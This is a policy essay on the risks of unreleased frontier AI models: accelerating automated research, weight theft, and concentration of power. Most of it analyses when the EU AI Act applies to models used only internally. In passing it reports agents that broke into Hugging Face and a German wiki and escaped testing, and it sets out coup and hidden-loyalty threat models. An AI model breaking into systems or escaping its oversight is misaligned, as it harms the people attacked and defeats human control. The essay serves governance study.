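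Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress, compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as showing that the company has already crossed it. METR is more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepts that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

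The doubling may have a more ordinary explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast that year. The change came with reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's models made a similar jump only in late 2025, so the company may have received the same one-off gain later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this explanation some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, but it appeared in April, months before METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic.

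OpenAI's figures show a sharper break. In November its chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which includes a record of the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. The record covers 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

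The cause of the break can't be determined from the break alone. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, loss should soon return to a gentler slope. Figures from the next few models would help settle this.

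Pretraining loss also leaves out a large part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A government that tracked only pretraining loss would have missed that improvement.

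Progress at Anthropic and OpenAI has almost certainly sped up. AI probably accounts for a good part of this at Anthropic, while the cause at OpenAI is less clear. The speed-up does not yet show that each gain will produce a larger one. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) examines each step of the feedback loop and finds the strongest new evidence for the first, that better models supply much more research labour. The doubling at Anthropic also counts against the extreme view that extra labour is nearly useless without faster growth in computing power, but it does not rule out that chips will limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. Davidson, whose earlier work for Forethought took the possibility of runaway progress seriously, thinks the question is still open.

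The danger to other countries comes from having less time to check each model for safety. If a proper safety review takes two months, a developer can finish one between models that arrive every six months, but not every six weeks. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use each better model as soon as they have it, which leaves less time to learn how it behaves before it starts building the next one.

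A developer can use its own models to speed up AI development without anything crossing a border. Gains from software need no new data centre, so there may be no construction to alert foreign governments. An import check examines only the model the company eventually offers for sale, perhaps several generations after the one that should have caused concern. If progress runs at twice its old pace, a developer that keeps a model internal for six months gets as far ahead of what the public can see as it once would have in a year. An importing state can still refuse the product, but by then it has lost time it could have used to prepare.

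### Theft before release

A thief needs only the file of weights, which sits on the developer's servers from early in training. METR adds that thieves may want the algorithmic secrets, the methods they could use to train their own model. Stix and colleagues list foreign governments, terrorist groups and rival companies among the possible intruders. Instead of taking the model, some may secretly run their own jobs on the developer's machines.

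Losing an unreleased model can be worse than losing one already on sale. The developer may not yet have trained it to refuse dangerous requests, and the weights do not include the separate filters that protect a public service. Outside specialists may never have tested it, so the victims of an attack would know little about what the attacker could do.

METR bases its argument for this pathway on how valuable frontier models are and how hard they are to defend, and does not cite an actual theft of one. Related evidence makes the argument less speculative. States and criminals already steal valuable files, and OpenAI's agents needed only days to get into Hugging Face, a company that knows AI well. By early 2025, 20 companies had promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to invest in protecting unreleased weights against outsiders and their own staff, but these promises do not show that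 the defences would hold against a government.

Keeping a model secret protects it a little from theft, because thieves cannot easily target a model they have never heard of. But secrecy also keeps everyone else from preparing for what the model can do. METR gives the example of image generators without the usual restrictions. People are easier to fool with a fake photograph if they don't know that a model can produce a convincing one of any scene.

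When a model is stolen, the model itself crosses the border, perhaps in full, but it avoids the import check because the developer has not offered it abroad and the thief will not declare it. If the thief later opened a commercial service, the importing state could apply its rules to that service. A foreign intelligence agency, or a gang that uses the model to break into banks, would not offer a service for the state to regulate.

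### Power for a company's leaders or its government

A model can also be dangerous because it does exactly what its users want. Stix and colleagues describe an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted use of their company's next model. They could use it to write persuasive material, find people's psychological weaknesses and plan complicated operations. Stix and colleagues extend this scenario to a coup. Seizing a government has traditionally required many people, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. A small group with enough capable AI could do without most of them.

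Power may also shift without anyone plotting it. A government might come to depend on one company's models for its most important strategic work, and the company's leaders would then have influence that no voter gave them. The leaders might hardly notice at first, since each new contract would look like ordinary business.

Insiders can also build their own interests into a model. The simplest way is through the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before every request. At one point, the system prompt of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, included an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Outsiders could discover this because Grok 3 was a public product, but they would have had little chance of finding it in an internal model. Stix and colleagues also consider a slower method, in which an employee alters training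 data so that a hidden loyalty passes from one generation of models to the next.

The home state's government may use the model itself. It could receive early access for national security reasons, or take over part of the developer's work, and use the model for intelligence analysis, cyberweapons or military command. The model would then be used outside the developer but would still never reach a foreign market. The home state's laws may also exempt such uses, as California's definition of catastrophic risk does by excluding lawful activity of the federal government.

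Other countries would face intrusions into their networks, manipulation of their politics or a sudden military disadvantage. An import check would normally catch none of this, although a foreign tester with enough access and some luck might find a hidden loyalty in a model that the company later sells. In the military case, other countries cannot rely on the home state to prevent the use either, because it would have ordered it.

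This is the most speculative of the four dangers. Stix and colleagues argue from constructed scenarios, and the worst of them require AI that surpasses the best human experts at persuasion, military command and hacking. A coup would also need people outside the company to obey orders, or machines able to replace them. Milder forms of the danger, in which a company or government gains a secret advantage in cyber operations, need much less.

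### Does most misuse need a public release?

Even so, import rules may cover most of the risk. A public model with 100 million users gives a million times as many people a chance to abuse it as a model used by 100 employees does, and some of those users will certainly be criminals. METR itself wants to keep checks before release, partly because they can stop knowledge about weapons of mass destruction from reaching large numbers of people.

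The objection is right about fraud, harassment and ordinary cybercrime. It is also partly right about insiders, because malicious employees are rare and a company can vet its staff in ways it cannot vet the public. It applies less to leaders, who may control the vetting and can direct far more computing power than any customer could afford.

The objection only partly applies to theft. As it supposes, a stolen model probably does the most harm when many people get hold of it, but a thief can make that happen by publishing the weights, even if the developer had decided not to release them. A hostile government needs only one copy and has good reason not to share it.

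The objection does not address the danger from rogue agents, which can cause harm without any user intending it. The number of human users is also a poor measure of how many agents are at work. Forethought estimated that the computing power used to train a frontier model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, so a model with 100 authorised users may have far more agents at work than the company has employees. Nor does the objection address automated research, which happens inside the company whether or not the model is ever released to the public.

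In mid-2026, released models probably still accounted for most of the expected harm. METR judged in March that only small rogue deployments were plausible, and it agreed that Anthropic's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe. But both judgements apply only to the models assessed at the time, and METR expected rogue deployments to become harder to stop within months.

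## When the EU AI Act applies to a model that has not been sold

The AI Act can apply to a model that has not been sold if the model has some link to the European Union. Having a team in Munich use the model may be enough. The Act does not apply merely because the model damages a computer in Munich, since none of the Act's triggers depends on where the harm occurs. Lawyers disagree about many of the cases in between. The disagreement became urgent in the summer of 2026, when it emerged that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other people's systems.

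### Systems and models have different triggers

The EU AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. A model is the trained part of a system, which also includes whatever lets people or other software use the model, such as a chat window, a set of tools or permission to run commands.

Article 2(1) lists whom the Act binds. Three of its points matter for a model that has not been sold:

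- (a) providers that place an AI system on the Union market or put one into service in the Union, and providers that place a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever they are based;
- (b) deployers of AI systems that are established or located in the Union;
- (c) providers and deployers in other countries, where the output of their AI system is used in the Union.

A provider develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority.

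Whether the Act applies depends partly on three definitions in Article 3. As in EU toy safety law, "placing on the market" (point 9) means the first commercial supply on the Union market, and "making available" (point 10) means any commercial supply there for distribution or use. "Putting into service" (point 11) means supplying a system for first use, either directly to a deployer or for the provider's own use in the Union, for the purpose the provider intended.

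A company's own use can therefore bring a system under the Act, but Article 2(1) has no matching phrase about putting a model into service.

The omission matters because the Act's duties on catastrophic risk apply to models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Duties on systems depend mostly on the system's purpose. The strictest cover high-risk uses such as recruitment and medical devices, and the Union has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. An agent that writes training code for its maker would rarely count as high-risk. A frontier developer's duties under the Act therefore depend almost entirely on whether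 its internal model counts as placed on the market.

### How internal use might count

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) examines how internal use could trigger the Act. For AI systems, the routes are fairly direct. Suppose a Californian developer gives an internal coding agent to engineers in its Dublin office. The developer has supplied a system for its own use in the Union, which is almost word for word the Act's definition of "putting into service". The definition of an AI system does not require outside users. The company, or its Irish subsidiary, is also a deployer in the Union. If the agent runs only in California and the Dublin engineers only use the research it produces, point (c) may apply instead.

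Pistillo offers two arguments that the Act covers the model inside the agent. The weaker one reads "placing on the market" to include supply to the company's own staff. It draws on the Union's 2023 deforestation regulation, which counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity, and on the Blue Guide, which describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. Pistillo doubts this argument because it would leave hardly any difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The Blue Guide also partly undercuts the argument, because the guide normally excludes products made for one's own use. The AI Act does cover own use, but only for systems.

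The better argument rests on the European Union's *Recital 97*. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. This one deals with a provider that builds its own model into its own AI system and then makes the system available or puts it into service. In that case the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Pistillo's reasoning goes like this:

1. To be useful inside a company, a model needs tools, permissions and an interface, and with these it becomes part of an AI system.
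2. The company puts that system into service when it supplies it to its own staff in the Union.
3. Under Recital 97, the model inside the system then counts as placed on the market.
4. The duties on general-purpose models apply, including those for systemic risk.

On this reading, only an unconnected model would stay outside the Act. Developers normally connect a model to tools before releasing it, so the duties could begin months before the model has any customers. Pistillo also argues that it would be inconsistent to exclude internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, because the Act would then cover a company's internal tools built on narrow, weaker models but not those built on frontier models. Pistillo concedes, though, that this result might fit the view that the Act deliberately treats models more lightly than systems. Kwon and Casper also think that a general-purpose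 model comes under the Act once its developer builds it into a system.

The third step is the easiest to challenge because it depends on a recital. Pistillo cites a 1989 judgment of the European Court of Justice, *Casa Fleischhandels*, for the principle that a recital may help interpret a rule, but the same sentence of the judgment adds that a recital cannot itself be a rule. Article 3(9) does not mention building models into systems. For the step to hold, a court would have to accept that Recital 97 merely explains what "making available" already meant, which is plausible but not certain.

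The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include some internal use in a list of ways to place a model on the market. Most of the list, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) reproduces, covers ways to distribute a model, such as online access, downloads, app stores and physical copies. The last example is a company's internal use of its own model, if the company could not supply its customers without that use or if the use affects people's rights in the Union. Pistillo correctly treats this example as confirmation that internal use can count, but it covers only internal use that meets at least one of those two conditions.

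The guidelines do not bind anyone outside the European Commission. The Commission will base its own enforcement on them, but it acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The case for a narrower reading

The recital that supports Pistillo's best argument also contains an exception. The duties on models "should in any case not apply" when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect anyone's rights. In the Commission's example, internal use that fails either condition counts as placing the model on the market.

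A frontier developer with customers would struggle to meet the first condition. If AI writes most of a company's code, as it does at Anthropic, it is hard to call that AI inessential to the company's products. The case is less clear for a model that only helps to research a distant successor. The start-up Safe Superintelligence could easily meet the condition because it has no product yet. The exception would therefore favour the developer furthest from selling a product, however capable its model.

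According to the next sentence of the recital, general-purpose models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of their possible harms. This could mean that the exception for internal processes is not available to frontier models. A developer's lawyers would reply that the "relevant" obligations are the ones that already apply, and that none apply before the model reaches the market. The first reading is more convincing, because a sentence containing "always" straight after an exception would otherwise be pointless.

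Article 3(63) is a greater difficulty because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Recital 97 limits this exclusion to models used "for the sole purpose of" those activities, but the article does not contain those words. Read literally, the article means that a model used for AI research inside the company is not a general-purpose model, even if the company also uses it for other work, such as payroll. On Pistillo's reading, the company has already placed the model on the market by building it into a working system, so the exclusion no longer applies. Both positions are coherent, and the choice between them again depends on how much weight one gives Recital 97.

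Two further exclusions apply to both systems and models. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo sees no conflict between this exclusion and the coverage of internal use, because the exclusion applies to a training run or an early test and ends when the company starts to use the result. But developers often keep testing and training a model that their staff already use, and the Act does not explain how to separate development from use. It is also unclear whether the exclusion covers every step from the first experiments to the last round of fine-tuning.

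Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company has specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Pistillo thinks very little automated AI research qualifies, because "specifically" and "sole" rule out a model built for many tasks. Recital 25 also keeps other systems under the Act even if researchers use them, and it contrasts scientific research with research aimed at products.

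Pistillo uses REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, to distinguish scientific research from product research. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, whereas scaling up production in a pilot plant is product research. By analogy, a company that trains a small model to misbehave so that it can study the misbehaviour is doing scientific research, while one that looks for ways to use its chips more efficiently is developing a product.

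The analogy helps with easy cases but works badly for large science, as Pistillo admits with the example of the Large Hadron Collider. The EU's data protection law takes a much broader view of scientific research, which includes privately funded work and technological development. Purpose is also hard to pin down, because a learning method discovered out of curiosity can become the basis of next year's product. A frontier model that both does research and writes billing software fails the "sole purpose" test under any definition. A model trained only for AI research is harder to classify, and this kind of model would matter most if AI systems began to accelerate AI research.

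The words "in the Union" also limit every route, and Pistillo notes that their meaning is unsettled. An engineer in Lyon who connects to a system in Oregon is probably using it in the Union, since a customer in Lyon would be. It is less clear whether a system is used in the Union when the people using it are in Oregon and the computers running it are in a rented data centre in Sweden.

### A model that stays in Texas

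Suppose a company in Austin trains a model with 10^26 operations, ten times the Act's threshold for systemic risk. It builds the model into an agent that 400 employees in Austin use to write code and run experiments. The company has no office or customers in the Union and does not plan to seek customers there.

The Act does not apply, however dangerous the model is. The company put a system into service in Texas, not in the Union, so the argument from Recital 97 does not apply. No deployer is in the Union, and nobody uses the output there. The research exclusions are irrelevant because the Act would not apply even without them. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, but a company that places nothing on the Union market is not a provider.

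The table changes one fact at a time.

| Change to the facts | Does the Act cover the system? | Does it cover the model? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| 20 engineers in a new Munich office use the agent | Yes, as a system put into service for the company's own use | Probably, through Recital 97 |
| The agent stays in Austin, but Munich staff use its research reports | Probably, through its output | Probably not |
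| The company sells a later version in the Union | Yes, for the version sold | Yes, for the version sold; the internal one only if it counts as the same model |
| The US military uses the agent in the United States | No | No |
| A German ministry uses the agent only for defence | No, under Article 2(3) | Unclear |
| A German ministry uses the agent to process tax returns | Yes | Yes |

Whether the Act applies depends most on the Munich engineers' use of the agent, which the company could end. If its lawyers did not want the Act to apply, they could cut off the office's access. The 20 people there would have to use an older tool, while the 400 in Austin carried on as before. A trigger that the company can avoid so easily gives it little reason to change how it develops the model.

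In the case of the research reports, the Act would cover the agent but impose few duties on it. Point (c) covers providers and deployers of AI systems but does not mention general-purpose models. Recital 97 does not treat the model as placed on the market, because the company has not put the agent into service in the Union. Recital 22 also refers to output that is *intended* for use in the Union, so a report that reached Munich by accident would probably not count.

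According to Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its first large pretraining run, and count everything the provider develops from that run as one model. If a company later sells a version developed from that run, the Act's duties can also cover the model's earlier history. But if the company used its internal model to help train a separate, smaller one and sold only that, the duties would not cover the internal model. A company that intends to sell a model may have to notify the Commission while still training it.

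Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of who does the work. INNOQ's *Article 2 Scope* lists this among the Act's key exclusions. Because the purpose must be exclusive, a ministry that also used the agent for payroll would lose the exclusion for that use. The exclusion refers to systems, so it is unclear how it applies to a model that a company supplies to a European ministry for defence. The US military does not need the exclusion as long as both the agent and its output stay outside the Union.

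### The Hugging Face and wiki cases

The research prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face was much like the model in Austin. None of the ordinary triggers applies to it unless some of the OpenAI staff who used it worked in the Union. Hugging Face's Paris office and European users make no difference.

*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's analysis for the think tank Centre for European Policy, reaches the same conclusion by different reasoning. Küsters points out that Article 2(8) excludes testing before market entry from the Act, and that the duty to report serious incidents under Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models already on the market. The incident, the most consequential in AI security so far, therefore probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well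 as those of certified aircraft, and wants the Commission to settle how companies should report incidents that happen during tests.

Küsters is probably right about the prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that took part in the same attack, is a harder case. If OpenAI had placed it on the Union market by early July, the exclusion for testing before market entry would no longer apply to it. Article 55 has no exception for incidents that a covered model causes in its maker's own laboratory. OpenAI may therefore have had to report GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack but not the prototype's, although the prototype was the more important of the two.

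A bolder argument would rely on point (c). An AI system's output includes decisions, so an agent that runs commands on a server in Frankfurt arguably has its output used there. If courts accepted this, the Act would apply to almost any cross-border intrusion by an agent. But nobody intended the output to be used in the Union, and even if the argument succeeded, point (c) would impose only the duties on systems, not the Article 55 duty to report serious incidents.

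The legal link is no stronger for the German wiki, although its connection to Europe is more obvious because the site and its moderator bore the consequences. OpenAI has not publicly identified the model, and agents do not become available on the Union market by posting on a German website.

OpenAI nevertheless sent the Commission an incident report. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that neither side has explained which duty the report was meant to meet. Companies can report out of caution, so the filing does not show that OpenAI accepted that the Act applied. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said only that such reports must be precise about the measures a company intends to take.

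If the Act did apply, the date of the report would matter, because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet their duties. According to TNW, the Code allows five days for reporting a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. If the agents hacked the wiki, as one outside expert argued, the five-day limit would be the natural one to apply. If they only flooded it with unwanted posts, there may have been no serious incident to report. OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before the company acknowledged it, so a five-day limit would have expired by then.

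### What European officials have said since

On 7 September MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation, reported the Commission as saying that internal use of a model, including the kind of testing that OpenAI and Anthropic had done, might count as placing it on the market. The Commission said it would assess each of the summer's incidents separately.

This leaves the question more open than the 2025 guidelines did. A company could argue that a hacking test is not an internal process essential to any product, especially if it will never sell the model. The Commission could answer that no responsible company releases a frontier model without such tests. That argument works for GPT-5.6 Sol but not for the prototype. The statement also does not change the requirement of a link to the Union.

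Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach did not give enough legal certainty. He wanted the Commission to explain how it interprets the exclusion for testing. He said the Act would need an update if the exclusion covered a model that had broken out of its test environment and entered the market on its own. Legally, however, a model cannot easily enter the market on its own, because placing it on the market requires somebody to supply it in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI did not supply anything to the wiki's moderator.

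Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, argued that an experimental agent loose in the real world cannot go unregulated. Article 2(8) gives this argument some support, because its exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data and check that the system complies. An accidental escape doesn't match that description well. Even if it did, the Commission would still need one of the triggers in Article 2(1) to bring the model under the Act.

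The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act but did not settle the question. It mainly simplifies duties and postpones some of them. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, three days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It did not change the triggers in Article 2(1) or the exclusions for research, testing and national security. It also kept the definitions of placing on the market, putting into service and a general-purpose model, as well as the duty to report serious incidents.

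### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises frontier models. It has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Most of those rules had already applied to new models for a year, but the Office could not yet issue fines. The wiki and Hugging Face incidents both happened before it gained that power.

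Articles 91 to 93 set out the Commission's powers over models. The Commission can demand documents and information from the provider. It can evaluate the model through an online interface or by accessing the source code. It can request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are the most it can impose. The first claim is contradicted by Article 93, which expressly includes restriction and withdrawal. His second claim is stronger, because Article 93 provides for requests, and the penalty for ignoring one is a fine. Withdrawing a model also does nothing about weights that are already on the internet.

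Under Article 101, the fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. A start-up with no sales could owe at most €15 million, which would be a minor expense for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

The July amendment gave the AI Office separate, stronger powers over AI systems. The Office is now solely responsible for most systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and for that developer's own use of them. This fits internal deployment fairly well, provided that the system falls under the Act. Officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms for as long as an inspection requires. They can also order a company to keep data and explain how its systems work. A company that refuses an inspection or ignores an order can face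 a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. For the developer with €20 billion a year, that is about €2.7 million a day.

The AI Office can inspect only premises in the Union. In the hypothetical, it could inspect the Munich office but not the headquarters in Austin, where the servers and nearly all the staff are.

By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, which MLex described as its first regulatory move under the Act. It was also working on the incidents with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Michael McNamara, who co-chairs the European Parliament's working group on AI, thought that the Act already gave the Commission the means to counter risks from agents, but that the Commission's AI Office needed more staff and resources. The other co-chair, Brando Benifei, called on the AI Office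 to obtain access to models and test them independently instead of relying on companies' own reports, according to Benton in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*.

None of this helps much with a model that has no link to the Union. The powers in Articles 91 to 93 apply to providers, and the company in Austin is not a provider. The AI Office could ask the company what it was building, but could not fine it for ignoring the request. Nor could anyone withdraw the model from the Union market, because it was never on that market.

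A company that keeps one model internal but sells another in the Union is still a provider of the one it sells. The AI Office has to learn about the internal model before it can act on it, however. Kwon and Casper note that signatories of the Code must provide a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market, while the main document for internal systems is a general safety framework. Employees can use the AI Office's confidential whistleblower tool, although those outside the Union may not know that it exists. The report on the model for sale may be a more dependable source. Pistillo points out that, under the Code, it must describe how the company plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to do so.

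## How far an importing market can influence development abroad

The company in Austin could ignore the AI Act because it wanted nothing from Europe. Most frontier developers want to sell in the European Union, a market of about 450 million people, and once a company plans to sell a model there, European law calls for safety work that starts long before the first sale. This gives the European Union market leverage, the influence an importing state has over a foreign developer that wants to sell in its market. The leverage is probably strong when precautions are cheap, but it weakens when they are expensive or hard to check from abroad.

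### Duties that begin with the training run

The Act's duties on systemic risk cover risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, as well as from its sale and use, and extend to the security of the model's hardware (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The duties apply from the start of pretraining (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*). A company that plans to sell a model in Europe therefore can't leave safety until just before launch.

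The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the details. Meta refused to sign the Code, according to the trade news site PPC Land. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it meets the same duties in another adequate way.

Four of the Code's measures matter most for development:

- Measure 1.2 requires quick, often automated tests at points the company chooses in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute or the moment when staff get access. Worrying results call for a deeper assessment. A full assessment is due at least once before the model goes on the market.
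- Measure 4.2 allows the company to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable.
- Measure 7.1 requires a Model Report that explains how the company trained the model and how it has used it, including any use in building or checking other models.
- Measure 7.3 requires the report to give the risk estimates, all the relevant test results with at least five random samples from each test, and the safeguards with their limitations.

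Although Measure 4.2 is tied to a market, on paper it could oblige an American company to halt a training run in America. But the company itself defines what risk is acceptable. The Code calls for a safety margin and measurable tiers of capability, at least one of them above what the model can do now, without specifying where the tiers should lie.

The AI Office also learns about most of this work late.

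| Duty | When the company must do it | When the AI Office hears |
|---|---|---|
| Notify that a model will pass the compute threshold | Within two weeks of knowing | At once |
| Adopt a general safety framework | Within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before sale | Within five business days of adoption |
| Run quick tests and act on the results | Throughout the model's life | In the Model Report |
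| Carry out a full risk assessment | At least before sale | In the Model Report |
| Write the Model Report | Before sale | By the day of sale, or up to 15 business days later if the Office accepts an interim report |

Suppose a company starts a large training run on 1 March and begins selling the model in October. The AI Office should have the notification by the middle of March and the framework in April. For the next six months, the office would normally have the company's general plan but no test results for the model. When the Model Report arrives, the company may have blacked out some of it, because the Code allows redactions that the home state's national security laws require.

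Even so, the Code asks for a lot. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices" and could meaningfully improve safety if enough companies adopt it. It also counts the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, as Pistillo notes, so signatories have to think about a danger that mostly arises inside their own offices. (Trade law may limit conditions on how a foreign model was trained, although the World Trade Organization's appeal judges accepted in 2001 an American import ban that depended on how foreign fishers caught shrimp.)

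### What a developer would pay to keep the market

A simple model shows how much of this a developer would do for the sake of European sales alone. The numbers are illustrative.

Let B be the profit from the European market, C the cost of complying during development, p the chance that the authorities detect a breach, and F the fine. Suppose that a company caught in breach pays the fine and also loses the market. It has three options:

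- comply and earn B − C;
- sell without complying and hide it, which earns (1 − p)B − pF on average;
- stay out of the market and earn nothing from it.

The company does better by complying than by staying out of the market if C is below B. It does better by complying than by hiding its noncompliance if C is below p(F + B), the average loss from hiding. It complies only if C is below both.

Suppose access to the market is worth $4 billion to a company (B) and the fine for a breach is $1.5 billion (F). That fine is 3% of a worldwide turnover of $50 billion, the maximum for a company of that size under the European Commission's *Article 101*. If the chance of being caught (p) is 0.3, the company will spend up to 0.3 × $5.5 billion, or $1.65 billion, on compliance. If compliance costs more than that, hiding the breach is more profitable, earning the company $2.35 billion on average.

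| Assumptions | Most the company would spend on compliance | What it does if compliance costs more |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3; a breach costs the fine and the market | $1.65 billion | Hides the breach |
| The same, but the fine is doubled | $2.1 billion | Hides the breach |
| The same as the first row, but p = 0.6 | $3.3 billion | Hides the breach |
| The same as the first row, but p = 0.8 | $4 billion | Leaves the market |
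| p = 0.3; a breach costs only the fine | $0.45 billion | Hides the breach |
| The model was never meant for Europe | Nothing | Carries on as before |

Doubling the chance of detection (p) has a much larger effect than doubling the fine (F), because detection also puts the $4 billion market (B) at risk. Once p passes B ÷ (F + B), here about 0.73, better detection has no further effect, because a company would rather leave the market than spend more than B on compliance.

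The fifth row may be closer to reality than the first. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can accept a company's promises to reduce the risk and make them binding, instead of asking it to withdraw the model. A large, popular model would probably stay on sale under such a deal. The fine could also be well below the maximum, since the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

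Testing and paperwork probably cost less than even this lower limit, though not much less. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites an estimate that the Act adds as much as 17% to the development costs of affected projects. For a model that costs $2 billion to develop, 17% is $340 million. The estimate covers AI projects in general and may fit frontier models poorly. If the true cost were a third higher, it would reach the $0.45 billion limit, but it would have to be nearly five times as high to reach $1.65 billion. A three-month halt that let a rival take the lead could easily cost several billion dollars, so an importing market has the least leverage over halting development, the precaution that matters most when a model turns out to be dangerous.

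The chance of detection is the hardest number to estimate, because most of the evidence about what happened during training comes from the company. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can ask about internal testing and safeguards before it evaluates a model. Testing the finished model reveals its abilities, but it won't show whether staff ignored an alarm during training.

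OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code before their agents broke into other people's systems in the summer of 2026. The AI Office could not yet issue fines, so the companies faced almost no penalty for neglecting these duties. The break-ins may have been a failure of the Code, but they are weak evidence of how well the duties would work if enforced.

The model also leaves out other reasons to take care, such as lawsuits, reputation, staff views, and rules elsewhere, because it measures only the incentive the importing market adds. Companies often spend more on safety than this calculation would justify.

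### Delays, regional versions and state projects

A company can also enter the market late. If the model would earn its $4 billion evenly over 16 months, skipping the first four costs $1 billion, and the company will wait if meeting the rules on time would cost more than that. Google similarly delayed its chatbot Bard, which it opened in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but in the EU only in July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had raised questions about privacy. The delay brought European users clearer information and more control over their data. The EU had useful leverage over the product, but people elsewhere had already been using it for months.

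An importing market has even less leverage when developers can offer a different version in each region. In September 2024 Meta released Llama 3.2, a family of models with downloadable weights. The licence did not allow people and companies based in the EU to use the versions that can process images, which Meta had already trained. This case and Bard show that large developers will treat Europe separately when that is easier than changing their plans. The AI Act was not the deciding factor in either case, and its duties on models did not yet apply.

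The AI Act makes some kinds of separation harder. Adding a filter for European customers does not remove the duties on the training run, because the European version comes from the same run as the others. To escape those duties, the company would have to train a separate model for Europe. If that cost $600 million, including sales lost because the model was weaker, the company would not spend more than $600 million to change how it develops its main model. The cost of a separate model is therefore a third limit on C.

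Yew and colleagues call this kind of behaviour "avoision", which keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. In their historical example, seed producers responded to European rules on genetically modified crops by using radiation and chemicals to alter plants, methods the rules did not cover. By 2025, when most of the AI Act did not yet apply, they had found little documented avoision of it, so their account is a prediction based on how firms have behaved elsewhere.

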